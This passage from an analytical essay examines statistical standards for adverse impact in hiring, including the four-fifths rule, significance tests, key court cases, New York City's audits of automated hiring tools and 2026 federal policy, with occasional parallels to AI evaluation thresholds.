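Here $n$ is the number of people chosen, $p$ is the group's share of the population and $x$ is the number chosen from the group. A random draw would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, with a standard deviation of 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The court wrote in a footnote that a social scientist would doubt that a large sample was drawn at random if the gap exceeded "two or three standard deviations". The p-value is about 0.05 at two standard deviations and about 0.003 at three, so the cutoff for significance could vary by a factor of nearly 20.

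In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the court applied the same arithmetic to teachers in a suburb of St. Louis. The district had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. If the hiring area included the city, 15.4% of available teachers were Black, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7% and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The court sent the case back for a lower court to decide which comparison was right. AI evaluators have the same problem when they choose which prompts represent real use, and a stricter significance level does not solve it.

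### Two cases in which the rules disagree

Suppose one employer selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men. A much larger one selects 48% of 20,000 women and 50% of 20,000 men.

| | 3 of 10 against 5 of 10 | 9,600 against 10,000, each of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| P-value | 0.65 | 0.00006 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.19 to 1.86 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

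The small employer fails the four-fifths rule on almost no evidence. If it had drawn the eight names from a hat, it would have failed 65% of the time, because it would have picked four women and four men in only 35% of draws, and every other split fails the rule for one sex or the other. The small-numbers exception in the guidelines would probably excuse this employer, but that wouldn't show that it treats women fairly, because the interval includes a ratio of 0.19.

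Chance is a very poor explanation for the large company's gap. But the whole interval is far above 0.8, so the disparity is almost certainly smaller than the one the rule is meant to flag. Whether it is practically significant depends on what "practical" means. The ratio of 0.96 is close to 1, but about 200 more women would have been selected if the company had selected both sexes at its overall rate.

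Both employers would be easier to judge if they reported the ratio with its interval and treated 0.8 as a margin. The small employer's result is inconclusive, while the large employer's shows a real disparity that is smaller than the margin. This standard requires more data than a significance test. If the rates stayed at 30% and 50%, the difference would become significant with about 50 applicants in each group, but showing that the ratio is below 0.8 with a 5% risk of error would take about 110 in each group.

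### Jones v. City of Boston

The Boston Police Department tested officers' hair for drugs every year. Maatman and Riley (2014) describe the lawsuit that Black officers brought over the tests from 1999 to 2006. Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine about 1.3% of the time, compared with just under 0.3% for white officers and cadets. The officers who sued argued that Black hair, especially after some cosmetic treatments, is more likely to absorb the drug from the surroundings.

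Black officers passed the Boston Police Department's test at about 99% of the rate of white officers, so the test easily satisfied the four-fifths rule. The trial court ruled for the city on that basis, according to DCI Consulting's *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department*. In 2014 the federal appeals court for New England reversed the ruling because the difference in pass rates was statistically significant, and the court would not also require practical significance.

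The judges thought such a requirement might have benefits in theory, but could find no way to apply it "in any principled and predictable manner". They also reasoned that a significance test already screens out many small differences, since detecting one takes a large sample, which most plaintiffs don't have. That reasoning holds for most workplaces, but much less for a hiring tool that screens hundreds of thousands of applicants or an AI evaluation with a million prompts.

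Industrial psychologists, who design and study hiring tests, have long argued that courts should consider the size of a difference in selection rates as well as its statistical significance. In a 2013 article subtitled *Being Big Is Worse Than Being Bad*, Rick Jacobs, Kevin Murphy and Jay Silva objected that significance tests penalize employers for having many applicants. The large company with rates of 48% and 50% would have to defend itself, but an employer that selected 12 of 40 women (30%) and 20 of 40 men (50%) would not, because that difference is not significant.

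The four-fifths rule has critics in the same profession. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitive and easy to calculate, but finds many ambiguities in how it is defined and used. In simulations published in 2006, Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Fred Switzer found that the rule often flags employers whose procedures treat both groups alike, and that adding a significance test reduces these false alarms. On this view, a finding of adverse impact should require a disparity that is both large and statistically significant.

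The Boston case shows why the size of a disparity is hard to define. The ratio of pass rates was 0.99, but Black officers failed more than four times as often as white officers. If 99.7% of white officers passed, up to 20% of Black officers could have failed without the test breaking the four-fifths rule. Failing could also end an officer's career, whereas a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. We think the appeals court was right to reject a size rule based on pass rates here, but that isn't a good reason to ignore size altogether. The court could have asked how many of the officers who lost their jobs would have kept them if Black officers had failed at the same rate as white officers.

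The other two steps of the officers' case remained. In 2016, the First Circuit confirmed that they had established a disparate impact. It accepted that the hair test was related to the job, but left open whether the department had refused a less harmful alternative.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool to screen people for a job in the city must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least 10 business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties start at \$500.

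The rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) specify which numbers auditors must calculate. For a tool that selects people, auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the federal guidelines. For a tool that gives scores, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. They calculate these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

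The city did not adopt the four-fifths threshold or any other, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be violating other anti-discrimination laws. The city also does not require a significance test or a confidence interval. It standardizes the measurement and leaves readers to judge how bad the result is and how sure they can be of it.

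Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. This rule does not reliably exclude uncertain ratios, because certainty depends on the number of people in a group, not its share of the data. In an audit of 200 applicants, a group of 10 is 5% of the data, so the auditor must report its ratio. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, even though that group is large enough for a fairly precise estimate.

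Comparing every group with the one selected most often can also make an unbiased tool look biased. The city's categories produce 14 combinations of sex and race. Suppose each contains 50 people and the tool gives everyone a 40% chance of selection. One group will have the highest rate by chance, and about eight of the other 13 will have ratios below 0.8, thus failing the four-fifths rule.

A comparison at the median can also hide a disparity that matters. If men's scores average 0.2 standard deviations higher than women's, and both follow a bell curve, women score above the median at about 0.85 times the rate men do. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, women get interviews at about 0.66 times the rate men do.

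### What reviewers found about compliance

Few employers have published an audit or a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

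The state's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the city's consumer protection department had missed. The department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). It had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). It also rarely looked for violations on its own initiative and reviewed audits inadequately (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

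Weak enforcement also affects which ratios are published. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 has more reason to keep it private, or to decide that its tool falls outside the law, than one with a ratio of 0.95. The published ratios are therefore probably higher than average, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how biased hiring software is in general.

### Federal enforcement in 2026

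The federal government has largely turned against the approach behind the four-fifths rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional.

The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the EEOC's approach "functions as a qualified racial-proportionality mandate", because employers that fear liability for unequal results will avoid them by making decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination. The office would let plaintiffs win only if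 the evidence strongly suggests that the employer discriminated on purpose.

The office writes that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, though it does not discuss the four-fifths rule itself. If so, a rule based only on significance would eventually flag every employer with enough applicants, while a size rule would spare those with small disparities. The office's complaint is therefore stronger against the ruling in the Boston case than against the four-fifths rule. But it proposes making all three steps of a lawsuit harder for plaintiffs rather than setting a minimum size for disparities. First, plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Second, an employer could defend almost any practice with a plausible link to the job. Third, plaintiffs would have to prove that an equally effective alternative exists.

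The government is moving to rescind the guidelines, but they still seem to be in effect. In July the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its own hiring rules. The EEOC plans a final rule to rescind them and a separate proposal on the related records, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. There is no sign that it had taken effect by early December 2026. In June the government renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirements through June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

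Employers can still face private lawsuits because the DOJ opinion does not change Title VII or take away people's right to sue under it, according to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stopped checking its selection rates because federal agencies had lost interest could still lose in court. This may also change, since the Supreme Court has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case. That case could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

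### What an outside rule gives auditors, and what it costs

A reader can compare two employers' published New York audits because both auditors had to calculate the same ratio. Readers can seldom compare system cards this way, since each developer designs its own tests. An outside threshold also stops an employer with a ratio of 0.78 from announcing that only ratios below 0.75 matter. Anthropic's uplift of 1.97, just under its limit of 2, would have been less open to suspicion if someone else had chosen the limit.

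Even when an outside rule sets the threshold, an employer can influence the ratio being tested. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.78. If it discourages ten of the women it would have rejected from applying, the ratio rises to 0.87 although it hires no more women. The federal guidelines include an exception for discouraged applicants to address this. An employer can also split its process into stages. If two tools used in sequence each have a ratio of 0.85, the overall ratio is 0.72. Whoever sets a threshold for AI systems would similarly have to say whether it applies to one model, to a product built from several, or to the change since an earlier version.

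The biggest problem with the four-fifths rule is that it applies one threshold to very unequal harms. A ratio of 0.7 could mean that an employer selects 1.0% of one group and 0.7% of another, a difference of 3 people in every 1,000. A ratio of 0.81 could mean 100% and 81%, a difference of 190 people in every 1,000. Only the first fails the rule. The rule also uses the same threshold for interview invitations and dismissals, whereas medical researchers can set a different margin for each outcome. It would also miss most of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in language models. At a selection rate of 50%, the 3-percentage-point effect they consider meaningful gives a ratio of 0.94, well above the threshold of 0.8.

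A regulator could reduce this drawback by requiring everyone to use the same calculation but setting separate limits for different decisions, with a stricter limit for dismissals than for interviews. It could also require audits to report the number of people affected and a confidence interval next to each ratio, so that readers would not mistake an uncertain result from a small group for a reliable one. Employers would complain that several limits are harder to follow than one, and they would lobby over each. But they would have to do so before the audits, and to a regulator that does not benefit from where the limits are set.
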